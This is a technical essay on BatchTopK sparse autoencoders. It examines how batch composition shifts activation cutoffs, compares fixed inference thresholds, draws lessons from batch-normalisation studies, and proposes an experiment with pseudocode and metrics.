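Evidence from mixture-of-experts models suggests that such thresholds can work. In *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models with Expert Choice, then gave each expert a fixed threshold for inference. The thresholds replaced the quota well only when it had applied to large batches during training. With batches of 512,000 tokens, the prediction loss was almost the same in training and evaluation (2.840 and 2.843), but with single sequences of about 2,000 tokens, it rose from 2.874 to 2.910. Ayonrinde's batches were also small, at 1,536 tokens, but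 they were shuffled, so the single-sequence result may overstate the problem for Feature Choice.

Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, applied a limit to each unit only during training. In every training batch, they kept only the highest fixed percentage of each unit's activations, to approximate its highest activations over all the data. At test time they kept every positive activation. Simple classifiers using these outputs recognised handwritten digits with an error rate of 1.2 percent, but removing the limit gives up the sparsity that makes individual tokens easier to interpret.

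The published training settings for Sampled-SAE include a running estimate of a threshold, which suggests that the autoencoder uses a fixed threshold at inference. The settings don't show whether it also selects a new pool of features for each batch. If it does, the active features still depend on the batch. Otherwise, features that the pool would have excluded can fire whenever they pass the threshold, and the autoencoder no longer follows the rule it was trained with.

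## What a fixed threshold cures and what it leaves

A fixed threshold stops the tokens in a batch from affecting one another's features, because the cutoff no longer depends on the batch. Average L0 can then differ between documents, which may be partly because their content differs and partly because one threshold does not suit every kind of text. Users benefit only if their software applies the threshold and the threshold came from mixed batches.

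### Estimating the threshold

Bussmann and colleagues apply BatchTopK to a number of batches, take the smallest activation that survives in each, and average the results:

θ = E_X[min{fᵢⱼ(X) : fᵢⱼ(X) > 0}]

Here X is a batch, fᵢⱼ(X) is the activation of feature j on token i after selection, and E_X is the average over batches. If the smallest activations kept in three mixed batches are 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, θ is their average, 1.5. At inference, the autoencoder uses JumpReLU with θ as the threshold for every feature, so feature j is active on token i only if its pre-activation is above θ.

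The pre-activation depends only on the weights and token i's activation vector, and θ is a constant. By definition, then, a token has the same active features whether the SAE encodes it alone, with the rest of its document, or in a mixed batch of hundreds of tokens.

The guarantee fails if the software rescales activation vectors using the batch itself. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) used the public library dictionary_learning in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. Their copy has an evaluation option, off by default, that divides every vector by the average vector length in its batch. With this option on, moving a token to a batch whose vectors are twice as long on average halves all its scores, apart from the bias, so a score of 2.0 becomes 1.0 and falls below a threshold of 1.5. The library's training code avoids the problem by estimating one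 scale factor from about 100 batches and adjusting the biases and threshold to match when it saves the autoencoder.

### Evidence and common practice

BatchTopK's developers found in 2024 that a fixed threshold performed slightly better than the batch cutoff on GPT-2 Small. They explained that the batch cutoff is a noisier version of the same threshold. If two mixed batches have cutoffs of 1.4 and 1.6, BatchTopK keeps a score of 1.45 in the first and drops a score of 1.55 in the second. A fixed threshold of 1.5 drops the 1.45 and keeps the 1.55. The threshold thus replaces weaker activations with stronger ones while average L0 stays about the same.

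The result comes from a single set of training runs, and noise may not explain all of it. If the threshold lets in slightly more than k features per token, that alone would improve reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues later adopted the threshold without repeating the comparison in their paper.

If noise is the right explanation, the threshold should help more on single-document batches, whose cutoffs vary more, but nobody appears to have published a test of this. The test would be easy to run with the code that Pach and colleagues used, which already records L0, reconstruction error and explained variance under both rules on held-out data. The only addition needed is held-out batches that each come from one document.

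Common software already replaces the batch rule with a fixed threshold at inference. SAELens, an open-source library for training sparse autoencoders, saves BatchTopK autoencoders as JumpReLU ones. According to Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, this lets users run the autoencoder without supplying a batch, and it works consistently at any batch size. SAELens does the same with the Matryoshka version of BatchTopK. According to the Kempner Institute's *Batch TopK SAE*, another library, Overcomplete, keeps the BatchTopK autoencoder but switches to a stored threshold in evaluation mode.

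*Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that the global threshold is meant to make an input's active features independent of the rest of the batch. Someone who loads an autoencoder saved by SAELens should therefore never see the batch effect. It remains a risk for people who write their own inference code or leave a library in training mode.

### Why average L0 differs between documents

Under the fixed threshold, the dense document in the earlier examples keeps its 90 active features per token and the sparse one keeps its 40, whereas the batch rule would give each 64. Researchers could read the difference between the two documents as useful adaptation or as a sign of poor calibration.

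One argument for adaptation is that BatchTopK was meant to give complex inputs more features and simple inputs fewer, which applies to documents as much as to tokens. Adaptation also matches how the decoder was trained. In a mixed training batch, the cutoff is close to the final threshold, so tokens like those in the dense document received about 90 features each, and the decoder learned to reconstruct them from that many. The fixed threshold still gives them about 90, whereas a budget of 64 for the document would reduce that number.

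θ may be poorly calibrated for a single document because it gives an average L0 of k only over the training mixture, and scores can shift for reasons other than the number of concepts in a text. A document whose activation vectors are all unusually long has more scores above θ even if its content is ordinary. A speech in Finnish may have few because an autoencoder trained on English has no features that match it well, so an average L0 of 20 would not show that the speech is simple.

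*Sparse but Wrong* offers indirect support for letting L0 vary. It argues that an autoencoder has a correct L0, which depends on how many underlying features are present in its training data. One experiment used artificial data with 50 known features, of which an average of 11 were present at a time. An autoencoder trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the features, while those trained with 5 or 18 learned mixtures of them. If the same holds for parts of a data set, a document with more features present needs a higher L0, and holding every document at 64 would be wrong for most of them. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment varied L0 in training, not between documents at inference.

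The same work suggests that a new threshold cannot repair a badly trained dictionary. One autoencoder started training with an L0 of 2, which rose gradually to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps. After 5,000 more steps at 11, many of its features were still wrong. Changing the threshold at inference does not alter the features, so it is even less likely to correct them.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, give evidence that general autoencoders can fit a narrow domain poorly. They trained JumpReLU autoencoders on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using activation vectors from two Gemma 2 models. At every L0 they compared, these autoencoders explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance than the general Gemma Scope ones. They argue that a dictionary trained on broad data uses its limited capacity for common, generic patterns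 and has little left for specialised ones.

Because the medical autoencoders kept their advantage at the same L0, the number of active features cannot explain it. They had learned better directions for medical text, which lowering the threshold on a general autoencoder would not provide. The size of the gain may not carry over to other domains, because the text was unusually narrow. About 94 percent of the examples came from a single collection of medical entrance exam questions, and the researchers put all their sources into a uniform format.

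A document's reconstruction error can help separate these explanations. A low L0 with a low error suggests that the text is simple for the autoencoder. If the error is high, the user can lower the threshold and see how much the error falls. A large fall suggests that the threshold was too strict for this text, and a small one suggests that the dictionary lacks the right features.

However, reconstruction error is only a rough guide to how accurate an autoencoder's features are. In the artificial data from *Sparse but Wrong*, an autoencoder trained with an L0 of 5, which was too low, had an error of 2.73, while one built from the true features and limited to the same L0 had a higher error of 4.88.

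On balance, the original threshold is the better default because it reproduces the allocation the autoencoder learned in training. A change in average L0 alone is not evidence of a problem.

### Recalibrating for a document or a domain

A user who dislikes the difference between 90 and 40 might choose a separate threshold θ_D for each document, so that average L0 returns to k:

E[N(θ_D) | D] = k

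θ_D satisfies the same equation as the batch cutoff when document D fills a large batch, so it suppresses or inflates the same features that BatchTopK would. Estimating θ_D on the first half of a document and applying it to the second half changes little if the halves are similar. Tokens in the second half would no longer affect one another, but their features would all depend on the first half.

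A compromise is to estimate one threshold for a whole domain, such as legal text, from many documents in it. The next table compares the choices for four invented documents of equal length, assuming that changing a threshold scales the feature counts of all documents in a domain by the same factor.

| Document | Domain | One global threshold | One threshold per domain | One threshold per document |
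|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Legal | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| Letter | Legal | 60 | 48 | 64 |
| Cookbook | Cooking | 60 | 80 | 64 |
| Menu | Cooking | 36 | 48 | 64 |

With one threshold per domain, the contract still has more active features than the letter, and a token's features do not depend on which other texts the user analyses. But the letter and the cookbook, which both have 60 features per token under the global threshold, now have 48 and 80. The contract and the cookbook appear equally dense, although the contract has many more features under the global threshold. Firing rates of individual features also become hard to compare between domains, as they are between batches with different cutoffs.

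The result also depends on how the user draws the boundaries between domains. A contract between a restaurant and its supplier could belong to either domain, and the choice would change its features. Declaring the domains before looking at the results at least prevents the user from picking the boundary that gives the most interesting features. To compare across domains, the user can return to the global threshold.

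There is also no strong reason for each domain to average exactly k. The researcher chose k for the whole training mixture, and *Sparse but Wrong* concludes that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0 even for that mixture. A domain threshold is easier to defend when it corrects a known problem. For example, if all of a domain's activation vectors are 1.3 times as long as usual for reasons unrelated to meaning, raising the threshold by the same factor would roughly undo the effect.

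### Leaving the autoencoder in training mode

Networks in PyTorch, the framework behind these libraries, have a training mode and an evaluation mode, and they start in training mode. Overcomplete replaces the batch rule with the threshold only when the user switches to evaluation mode. In *Training SAEs*, Stevens gives sample code that works the same way and warns that BatchTopK needs a learned threshold to prevent effects within the batch.

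In Stevens's code, forgetting to switch to evaluation mode also changes the stored threshold, because every pass through the autoencoder in training mode updates it. A user who analyses a long contract this way gets the wrong features for the contract and a changed threshold for every document that follows. Switching to evaluation mode afterwards does not restore the old value. Turning off gradient calculation, which many users do at inference to save memory, does not prevent the update, because it leaves the autoencoder in training mode.

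Overcomplete has a further problem, because its budget setting counts activations for the entire batch, not per token. A budget of 131,072 gives 32 activations per token in a training batch of 4,096 tokens. If the user leaves the autoencoder in training mode and runs a prompt of 512 tokens, the same budget allows 256 per token. Many extra features would then activate, whether or not the prompt was dense.

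The dictionary_learning code makes this mistake less likely. It uses the threshold unless the calling code explicitly selects the batch rule, whatever mode the network is in. But it starts estimating the threshold only after training step 1,000. Until then the stored value is −1, so an autoencoder saved that early activates every feature with a positive score. Stevens's code does the same if the threshold is still zero. Either failure should be easy to notice, because average L0 would be far above k.

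### Estimating the threshold from homogeneous batches

The estimator relies on mixed batches. If each batch comes from one document, the formula averages the documents' separate cutoffs, and this average may differ from the single cutoff that gives an average L0 of k over the whole collection.

Suppose k = 64 and a collection has two equally long documents. At the pooled cutoff, the dense one averages 90 active features per token and the sparse one 38, for an overall average of 64. To average 64 on its own, the dense document must lose 26 active features per token and the sparse one must gain 26. How far each cutoff has to move depends on the number of scores per token in each unit of score near it, which the example treats as constant.

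| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Density in the dense document | 130 | 65 |
| Density in the sparse document | 65 | 130 |
| Dense document's cutoff, relative to the pooled cutoff | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Sparse document's cutoff, relative to the pooled cutoff | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Average of the two cutoffs, relative to the pooled cutoff | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Average L0 at that threshold | 74 | 54 |

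The same two averages of 90 and 38 can therefore produce a threshold that is too low or too high. Example 1 is probably closer to real text, since a document with many scores above the cutoff is likely to have many near it too. If so, estimating from single documents would usually set the threshold too low and admit too many features, but nobody appears to have measured this.

Very sparse documents also lower the average. If a document has fewer than k positive scores per token, BatchTopK keeps them all, and the smallest may be barely above zero. That smallest score still counts toward the average, even though it is almost useless for choosing a threshold.

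Shuffling tokens from many documents before estimating the threshold solves the problem. A user can also pool the pre-activations from a large collection of documents and take the value that only a fraction k/F of them exceed, where F is the number of features. With k = 32 and 12,288 features, this keeps the highest 0.26 percent of pre-activations. The order of the documents doesn't affect this cutoff, but the collection still has to resemble the text the threshold will be used on.

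### Fine-tuning on one topic

Many programs estimate the threshold during training as a running average, updating it after each batch:

new θ = β × old θ + (1 − β) × smallest surviving activation

The threshold is a running average over batches, stored for later use much like the statistics in batch normalisation, a common neural network component. The weight β determines how quickly earlier batches lose influence, since a fraction βᵐ of the original value remains after m updates. If someone fine-tunes a general autoencoder on tax law while the average keeps updating, the threshold will gradually reflect tax law batches instead of the earlier mixed ones.

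| Weight on the old value, β | Updates until about 10% of the original remains | Tokens, with 4,096 per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 4,096 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 90,000 |
| 0.999 | 2,300 | 9.4 million |

"Momentum" can mean the weight on the old threshold or the weight on the new value, so users need to check the code. The Kempner Institute's documentation for Overcomplete gives a default momentum of 0.9 but not the formula. If that is the weight on the old value, about 10 percent of the original threshold remains after 22 updates. In Stevens's code, momentum is the weight on the new value, so a setting of 0.9 leaves 10 percent after one batch. The dictionary_learning code puts a weight of 0.999 on the old value, so its threshold changes the slowest of the three.

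Even that weight does not preserve the original threshold through a long run. Karvonen's fine-tuning experiments used 25 million tokens, although they used TopK, not BatchTopK. At 4,096 tokens per batch, a BatchTopK run of that length would make about 6,100 updates and leave 0.2 percent of the original threshold's contribution.

Suppose the original threshold is 1.5 and every batch about tax law has a cutoff of 2.0. With β = 0.9, the threshold reaches about 1.95 after 22 updates. The autoencoder then drops scores between 1.5 and 1.95 on every text, including novels and recipes. Analysing those texts in mixed batches does not bring the features back, because the higher threshold is now saved as part of the autoencoder.

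Freezing the threshold during fine-tuning only partly solves the problem, because training also changes the weights, which may raise or lower the scores. It is safer to estimate the threshold again after fine-tuning, with the weights fixed. The batches used for this estimate should mix general text if the autoencoder is meant for general use, or many tax law documents if it is meant only for tax law.

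## What batch normalisation shows about homogeneous test batches

Researchers have measured the effect of homogeneous test batches in image recognition, but apparently not in BatchTopK autoencoders. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which, like BatchTopK, can make the result for one input depend on the rest of the batch. In one experiment, filling each test batch with images of a single class cut accuracy from 95 percent to about 20 percent. BatchTopK autoencoders may also perform worse on homogeneous batches, but the two methods differ too much to estimate the size of the drop from this result.

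### Batch statistics and stored averages

Each layer of an image network has many channels, which respond to patterns such as edges or fur. Batch normalisation centres and rescales each channel separately. If x is a value in the channel, μ is the channel's mean and σ is its standard deviation, the output is

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where γ and β are constants learned in training. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch, so an image's values depend on the other images in it. Ioffe (2017), in *Batch Renormalization*, calls this dependence undesirable at inference, where networks normally use running averages of μ and σ stored during training. The stored averages correspond to the fixed threshold of a BatchTopK autoencoder.

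Some methods return to batch statistics at inference. If all the test images are foggy, averages from clear photographs don't describe them, and new statistics can correct for the fog. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), Schneider, Rusak and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. Recalculating the statistics separately for each type and severity of corruption raised a standard network's accuracy from 39.2 to 50.7 percent. When they shuffled all the corruptions together, accuracy barely changed, going from 38.9 to 39.1 percent.

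A homogeneous batch can therefore be an advantage, but most of the gain remains even when an image's result doesn't depend on the other images in its batch. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, calculated statistics from the first batch of each corrupted set and reused them for every later batch. The results were only slightly worse than with new statistics for each batch, so most of the benefit came from adjusting to the type of image. If a batch cutoff had a similar benefit for legal text, a threshold estimated once from many legal documents could probably provide most of it.

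Batch statistics can also do harm when there is nothing to correct. Nado and colleagues found that using them lowered accuracy from 62.0 to 58.3 percent on ImageNet-v2, a newer collection of ordinary photographs. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) lists three conditions that methods of this kind may rely on: the test images all have the same type of shift, they arrive in batches, and the classes are evenly represented. A batch from one class does not meet the last condition.

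### Batches from one class

Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, explain the problem with an example. Two equally common classes have scores centred on −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier that separates them at zero is right about 98 percent of the time. If seven eighths of the test examples come from the negative class, the overall mean becomes −1.5, and moving it back to zero adds 1.5 to every score. The negative class is then centred on −0.5, so many of its scores fall on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy drops to about 73 percent. If all the examples were negative, moving their mean to zero would make the classifier right only half the time.

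Burns and Steinhardt found the same pattern on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted images in ten classes. They recalculated the normalisation statistics on test sets with progressively fewer classes, while the network could still predict any of the ten. Accuracy fell as they removed classes, to below 50 percent with only one left. Because the statistics came from the entire restricted test set, a larger sample of the same class would not have helped.

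The damage came mostly from the later layers. When Burns and Steinhardt kept the stored averages in the last 16 of the network's 37 normalisation layers, accuracy stayed high even when a batch contained a single class. Keeping them in early layers instead did not help. Burns and Steinhardt suggest that early layers capture edges and colours, which most classes share, while later layers capture patterns specific to a class. In a later layer, the mean of a single-class batch therefore contains much of the information that identifies the class, and batch normalisation subtracts that mean.

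A later study, *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024), found a larger fall, even on clean images. It used batches of 500 CIFAR-10 images. Replacing stored averages with statistics from single-class batches lowered accuracy by 75.1 percentage points, from 95.0 percent to about 20 percent, where random guessing would give 10. On the most heavily corrupted images, accuracy fell from 59.2 to about 17 percent, so any benefit from correcting the corruption was far smaller than the harm from having one class.

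When Vianna and colleagues took statistics from one class and tested the network on all ten, accuracy fell most on that class. On the other classes, it fell less or rose slightly. Their explanation is that in later layers the classes form separate clusters in roughly perpendicular directions, so subtracting the mean of one cluster moves that class towards the decision boundary but hardly affects the others.

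Keeping stored averages in the channels most sensitive to class, and in more channels at later layers, reduced the harm. On clean single-class batches, the loss shrank from 75.1 to 8.0 points. On the most corrupted images, this mixture of stored and batch averages did 3.8 points better than stored averages alone, so some channels could adjust to the corruption without removing information about the class.

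Blending stored and batch statistics in every channel gives less protection. Schneider and colleagues proposed a formula for this:

blended mean = [N/(N + n)] × stored mean + [n/(N + n)] × batch mean

Here n is the number of images in the batch, and N controls how much the stored mean counts. With N = 16, the batch mean has a weight of one third for 8 images and 93 percent for 200, a common batch size for corrupted CIFAR images according to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026). The formula gives a larger batch more weight as if its mean were more reliable, but a larger batch from one class only measures that class more precisely. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a long run of one class, whose statistics capture the class and not the corruption.

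### The same images in a different order

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the closest recent counterpart to the missing autoencoder experiment in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*. They took a network trained on photographs and tested it on paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They kept the network's weights and the set of test images the same, but changed the order in which the images arrived, in batches of 64. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

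| Order of arrival | Batch statistics | Stored averages |
|---|---|---|
| All three styles mixed | 59.67% | 50.88% |
| Gradual change from one style to the next | 59.08% | 50.88% |
| One style at a time | 58.17% | 50.88% |
| One class at a time within each style | 22.65% | 50.88% |

With stored averages, order makes no difference. With batch statistics, grouping by style scores only 1.5 points lower than mixing, whereas grouping by both style and class scores 37 points lower. The result for mixed styles differs from Schneider and colleagues' finding that shuffling removed the gain, possibly because paintings, cartoons and sketches differ from photographs in similar ways, so a single correction helps with all three.

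The effect of a homogeneous batch therefore depends on what its images have in common. Normalisation removes whatever they share, which helps if that is fog but hurts if it is the class the network should identify. Something similar may be true of text. A higher cutoff could help by correcting for long activation vectors, but it would discard information from a document that is dense in content.

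Some researchers now avoid the problem by keeping test images independent. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) reports results with and without batch statistics, but its main comparison rules out normalising an image with its evaluation batch, on the grounds that such normalisation already adapts the network to the test data.

### When the training batches are not random

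Ioffe studied the opposite case, where the training batches had the unusual structure. Each training batch of 32 contained two images from each of 16 classes, chosen from ImageNet's 1,000. At test time the network used stored averages as usual.

| Training batches and method | Test batches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random images, batch normalisation | Stored averages | 78.3% |
| Pairs from the same class, batch normalisation | Stored averages | 67% |
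| Pairs from the same class, batch normalisation | Batch statistics, also with pairs | 76.5% |
| Pairs from the same class, Batch Renormalisation | Stored averages | 78.5% |

Ioffe suspected that the network had learned to recognise images paired with another from the same class, and so did worse when classifying them one at a time. Giving the test batches the same structure recovered most of the lost accuracy. However, that test also replaced the stored averages with batch statistics, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the pairs alone. Separating the two images of each pair during training also raised accuracy, to 77.4 percent.

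Batch Renormalisation, Ioffe's remedy, keeps batch statistics in training but adds a correction to each channel:

(x − μ)/σ = [(x − μ_batch)/σ_batch] × r + d

where r = σ_batch/σ and d = (μ_batch − μ)/σ, and μ and σ are now the running averages. The corrected value is the one the network will use at inference, so the network has much less opportunity to rely on the other images in the batch.

Stored averages did not fix the network trained on pairs, because it had already learned to depend on the pairs. Likewise, a fixed threshold may not fix a BatchTopK autoencoder that was fine-tuned with the batch rule on one document at a time. Shuffled training batches avoid this risk.

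### Where the analogy fails

Both methods use statistics of the whole batch, so they can remove real differences between groups when each batch contains only one group. Batch normalisation can remove the average activation that distinguishes one class from another, and BatchTopK removes differences in average L0 between documents. The image experiments therefore support the concern that homogeneous batches can do harm, but the 75-point fall in accuracy is a poor guide to how much harm to expect from BatchTopK.

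Batch normalisation changes every value in a channel, including the strongest. Suppose a "fur" channel has values of 4, 5, 5 and 6 on four pictures of dogs. Subtracting the batch mean gives −1, 0, 0 and 1, which removes the evidence that all four animals have fur. BatchTopK, by contrast, removes only scores below the batch cutoff. If a "tax" feature has the same four scores in a tax guide and the cutoff is 3, all four stay unchanged. The finding that batch normalisation does the most harm to the class filling the batch therefore does not imply that BatchTopK removes the features of a document's own topic.

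Batch normalisation has a mean and standard deviation for every channel, so a single-class batch changes them wherever a channel responds differently to that class. BatchTopK instead has one cutoff for the whole dictionary, which need not change just because a document has more topic features than usual. Feature Choice is closer to batch normalisation in this respect because it has a separate limit for each feature.

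Burns and Steinhardt's network also differs from an autoencoder in that it normalises its values 37 times, and each normalisation affects the input to the next layer. An autoencoder usually makes one selection at one layer of the language model, so errors cannot build up through later selections. The image results may still be a reason to test several layers, since documents could differ more in their number of strong pre-activations at some layers than at others.

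A mean depends on all the values in a channel, whereas the batch cutoff depends on the small fraction of scores in the upper tail, which can be hard to estimate from a small sample. Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, adjusted the whole distribution of each channel instead of just its mean and spread. The highest value in samples of 128 was consistently below the highest in a reference sample of 10,000. A more careful estimate of both tails raised average accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 30.8 to 33.7 percent with batches of 128, but only from 33.7 to 34.6 percent with batches of 512.

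One extreme value hardly affects the BatchTopK cutoff, whereas it can greatly change a maximum. With 4,096 tokens and k = 32, the cutoff is the 131,072nd highest score in the batch. But a slight change in the distribution can greatly change the number of scores above a fixed point in the tail. Suppose an autoencoder has 12,288 features with normally distributed pre-activations, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.8 keeps about 31 features per token. In a document where the standard deviation is 1.1, the same threshold keeps about 67.

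If that document fills a batch with a budget of 31 features per token, the cutoff rises from 2.8 to about 3.1, and BatchTopK drops more than half of the features that the threshold would keep. Real pre-activations do not follow a normal distribution this closely, but the example shows how a 10 percent difference in spread could remove many features, all with scores close to the threshold.

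## How to test for the effect

One way to test for the effect is to encode the same activation vectors in a mixed batch and in a batch from one document or topic, then compare which features are active. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published this experiment. It would need only an existing BatchTopK autoencoder and a few hundred long documents.

### The nearest existing measurements

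The closest published comparison is between the batch rule and a fixed threshold, not between kinds of batch. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained BatchTopK autoencoders on two versions of GPT-2 Small, one with extra training to resist small disturbances of its input. The main reconstruction errors, which apparently use the batch rule, were 1.1601 for the standard model and 1.1293 for the resistant one. With a fixed threshold, they were 0.5 and 0.3 percent lower, at 1.1546 and 1.1262.

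The threshold errors come from one training run and the main errors are averages of three, so some of the difference may be variation between runs. *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs*, the forum post that introduced the method, also reported a slight advantage for the threshold. Both results are for general web text, so they are weak evidence about what happens when one contract fills the batch. The post left the effect of batch size to future work.

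Other researchers have avoided the problem without measuring it. Levinson used fixed thresholds to avoid it but did not report how much the batch rule would have changed the results. Lubana and colleagues treat the whole data set as one batch in their mathematical analysis of BatchTopK for simplicity, which leaves only one cutoff.

### The same vectors in five settings

The researcher runs the language model once on each document and reuses the saved activation vectors in every setting, so that each token's context stays constant.

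A reasonable start would be 200 documents of 5,000 tokens each, spread over at least ten topics. Storing one Gemma 2 2B vector for each of these million tokens would take about 4.6 gigabytes, at 2,304 numbers per vector and two bytes per number. Every document begins with the same short instruction, such as "Summarise the following text", so that it also counts as a templated prompt.

Each batch of 4,096 tokens contains 64 target tokens from one document and 4,032 companions. The researcher encodes the same target tokens in five settings:

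- **Random:** the companions come from many unrelated documents without the instruction.
- **Same document:** the companions are other tokens of the target document.
- **Same topic:** the companions come from other documents on the topic.
- **Same template:** the companions come from short prompts on unrelated subjects that use the same instruction, so its fixed words fill much of the batch.
- **Fixed threshold:** the companions have no effect.

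The template setting matters because interpretability researchers often study templated prompts. Elimadi's main task, for example, used 1,000 prompts built from two sentence templates.

The random setting is necessary because cutoffs differ slightly even between mixed batches. Drawing 20 sets of random companions for each group of targets would show how much change to expect from chance alone. The fixed threshold θ should come from mixed batches of other documents, so that the test text does not influence it.

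In the pseudocode, Z[t, j] is the score of feature j on token t, n is the batch size, and k is the per-token budget used in training.

```
for each document D:
    X[D] = vectors from one pass of the language model
    Z[D] = max(0, W·X[D] + b)

for each group T of target tokens:
    F = pairs (t, j) in T with Z[t, j] > θ
    for setting in random, document, topic, template:
        C = n − size(T) companions for this setting
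        c = (n × k)-th largest score in T and C together
        B = pairs (t, j) in T with Z[t, j] ≥ c and Z[t, j] > 0
        save c and compare B with F
```

The code works out the cutoff itself instead of calling a library's encoder, because the library may silently apply a stored threshold.

### Measurements

The shift in cutoff is the batch cutoff minus the fixed threshold:

Δc = c − θ

The shift alone does not measure harm, because the number of features affected depends on how many scores lie between c and θ.

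The mean L0 of a document under the fixed threshold shows how unusual the document is. If N(t) is the number of scores above θ on token t, and document D has n_D tokens, then

L_D = (1/n_D) × sum of N(t) over the tokens of D

The standard deviation of L_D across documents is more informative than the average of k − L_D, the change that single-document batches cause. That average would be misleading because gains and losses cancel. With 200 documents, the standard deviation has a standard error of about 5 percent of its value if the document averages are roughly normally distributed.

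The remaining set measures compare the features that are active on a token under the fixed threshold, F, with those active under the batch rule, B. Vertical bars mean the number of features in a set:

Jaccard overlap = |F ∩ B| / |F ∪ B|

suppression rate = |F \ B| / |F|

inflation rate = |B \ F| / |F|

The Jaccard overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. F \ B contains the suppressed features, and B \ F contains the inflated ones. For a whole document, the researcher should sum the numerators and denominators separately over its tokens before dividing. Averaging the per-token overlaps instead would count a token with one active feature as much as a token with a hundred.

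With one threshold for all features, either F contains B or B contains F. The Jaccard overlap is therefore the smaller count divided by the larger, which adds nothing to the two rates. It is still useful for comparison with other studies, and it adds information when the thresholds differ between features, as Levinson's do.

The firing-rate ratio shows which features change most:

r_j = firing rate of feature j under the batch rule / firing rate under the fixed threshold

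A ratio of 0.25 means the batch rule removes three quarters of the feature's activations. Ratios for rare features are noisy, so among 16,000 features some will have extreme ratios by chance. The researcher can select the features with extreme ratios on half of the documents and check them on the other half. Mei and Ma (2026) took a similar precaution in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* by selecting features on some variants of a prompt and testing them on others.

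Reconstruction error is the share of variance that the autoencoder fails to explain:

e = sum of ‖x − x̂‖² / sum of ‖x − m‖²

Here m is the average vector of the general collection, which keeps the denominator the same in every setting. A sparse document usually has a lower error under the batch rule because it gets more features, so errors for single documents are hard to compare. The two rules use about the same number of activations over the whole collection, so the total error is a fairer test.

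The fixed-threshold rule must also leave the surviving scores unchanged. Pach and colleagues write their inference rule as ReLU(x − γ), where γ is the threshold. As written, this rule keeps the same features as JumpReLU but subtracts γ from each score it keeps, which would change the reconstruction even if the active features were identical.

The last measurement is the difference in the language model's loss between the two sets of reconstructions:

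Δloss = loss with batch-rule reconstructions − loss with fixed-threshold reconstructions

The model needs a whole document for this, so in the random setting the researcher has to encode the document in groups of 64 tokens, each in a different mixed batch, and then put the reconstructions back in order.

### One token in every setting

Suppose a token has positive scores of 5.0, 3.2, 2.4, 1.9, 1.6, 1.3, 1.1 and 0.6, and the fixed threshold is 1.5. The cutoffs in the table for the four kinds of batch are invented.

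| Setting | Cutoff | Shift | Active features | Jaccard overlap | Suppression rate | Inflation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 1.50 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 1.55 | +0.05 | 5 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Same topic | 1.70 | +0.20 | 4 | 0.80 | 20% | 0% |
| Same document | 2.00 | +0.50 | 3 | 0.60 | 40% | 0% |
| Same template | 1.00 | −0.50 | 7 | 0.71 | 0% | 40% |

In the same-document batch, the token loses the features with scores of 1.9 and 1.6. Three of its five features remain, so the suppression rate is 2/5 and the overlap is 3/5. In the template batch, the token keeps all five and gains two more, with scores of 1.3 and 1.1, so the inflation rate is 2/5 and the overlap is 5/7.

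The two batch results differ more from each other than either does from the fixed-threshold result. For the same vector, seven features are active in at least one of the document and template batches, but only three are active in both, an overlap of 0.43.

### Controls

The most important alternative explanation is token norm, the length of the activation vector, because a few long vectors can raise the cutoff whatever their topic. In Levinson's data from GPT-2 large, the norm averaged 133 with a standard deviation of 225, so a small number of tokens had extremely long vectors.

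To control for differences in norm, the researcher can group all tokens by norm and draw the other tokens in the random batch from each group in the same proportions as in the same-document batch. The longest few vectors matter most, so the top 1 percent needs groups of its own. If the difference between the random and same-document settings disappears after matching, norms probably caused it.

A test should also report reconstruction error separately by vector norm. Naihin and Stambler's standard and cosine autoencoders explained about the same share of the variance overall. But on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors, the standard one scored −184 and the two cosine versions scored 0.25 and 0.33, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average.

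The test should exclude start-of-text tokens from every batch, including those used to estimate θ. The interpretability company Goodfire excluded them from training in an experiment on Gemma 2 2B, where activations at the start of a sequence are far larger than usual. But the GPT-2 autoencoder of Bussmann and colleagues used very few features on them. These tokens could therefore raise or lower the cutoff, and a mixed batch of short texts contains many more of them than a batch from one long document.

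Random companions should also come from the same range of positions as the document's tokens, because L0 can rise late in long documents. Otherwise the experiment might compare late tokens with early ones, and the difference could look like an effect of the document.

The researcher should repeat the test with batches of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, keeping the targets at one in 64. Random cutoffs should vary less as the batch grows. But a difference caused by the document should mostly remain, according to the variance formula for single-document batches.

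A TopK autoencoder is a negative control, since its active features should be the same in every batch setting. Any difference beyond rounding would point to a bug, such as a batch-dependent rescaling of the vectors.

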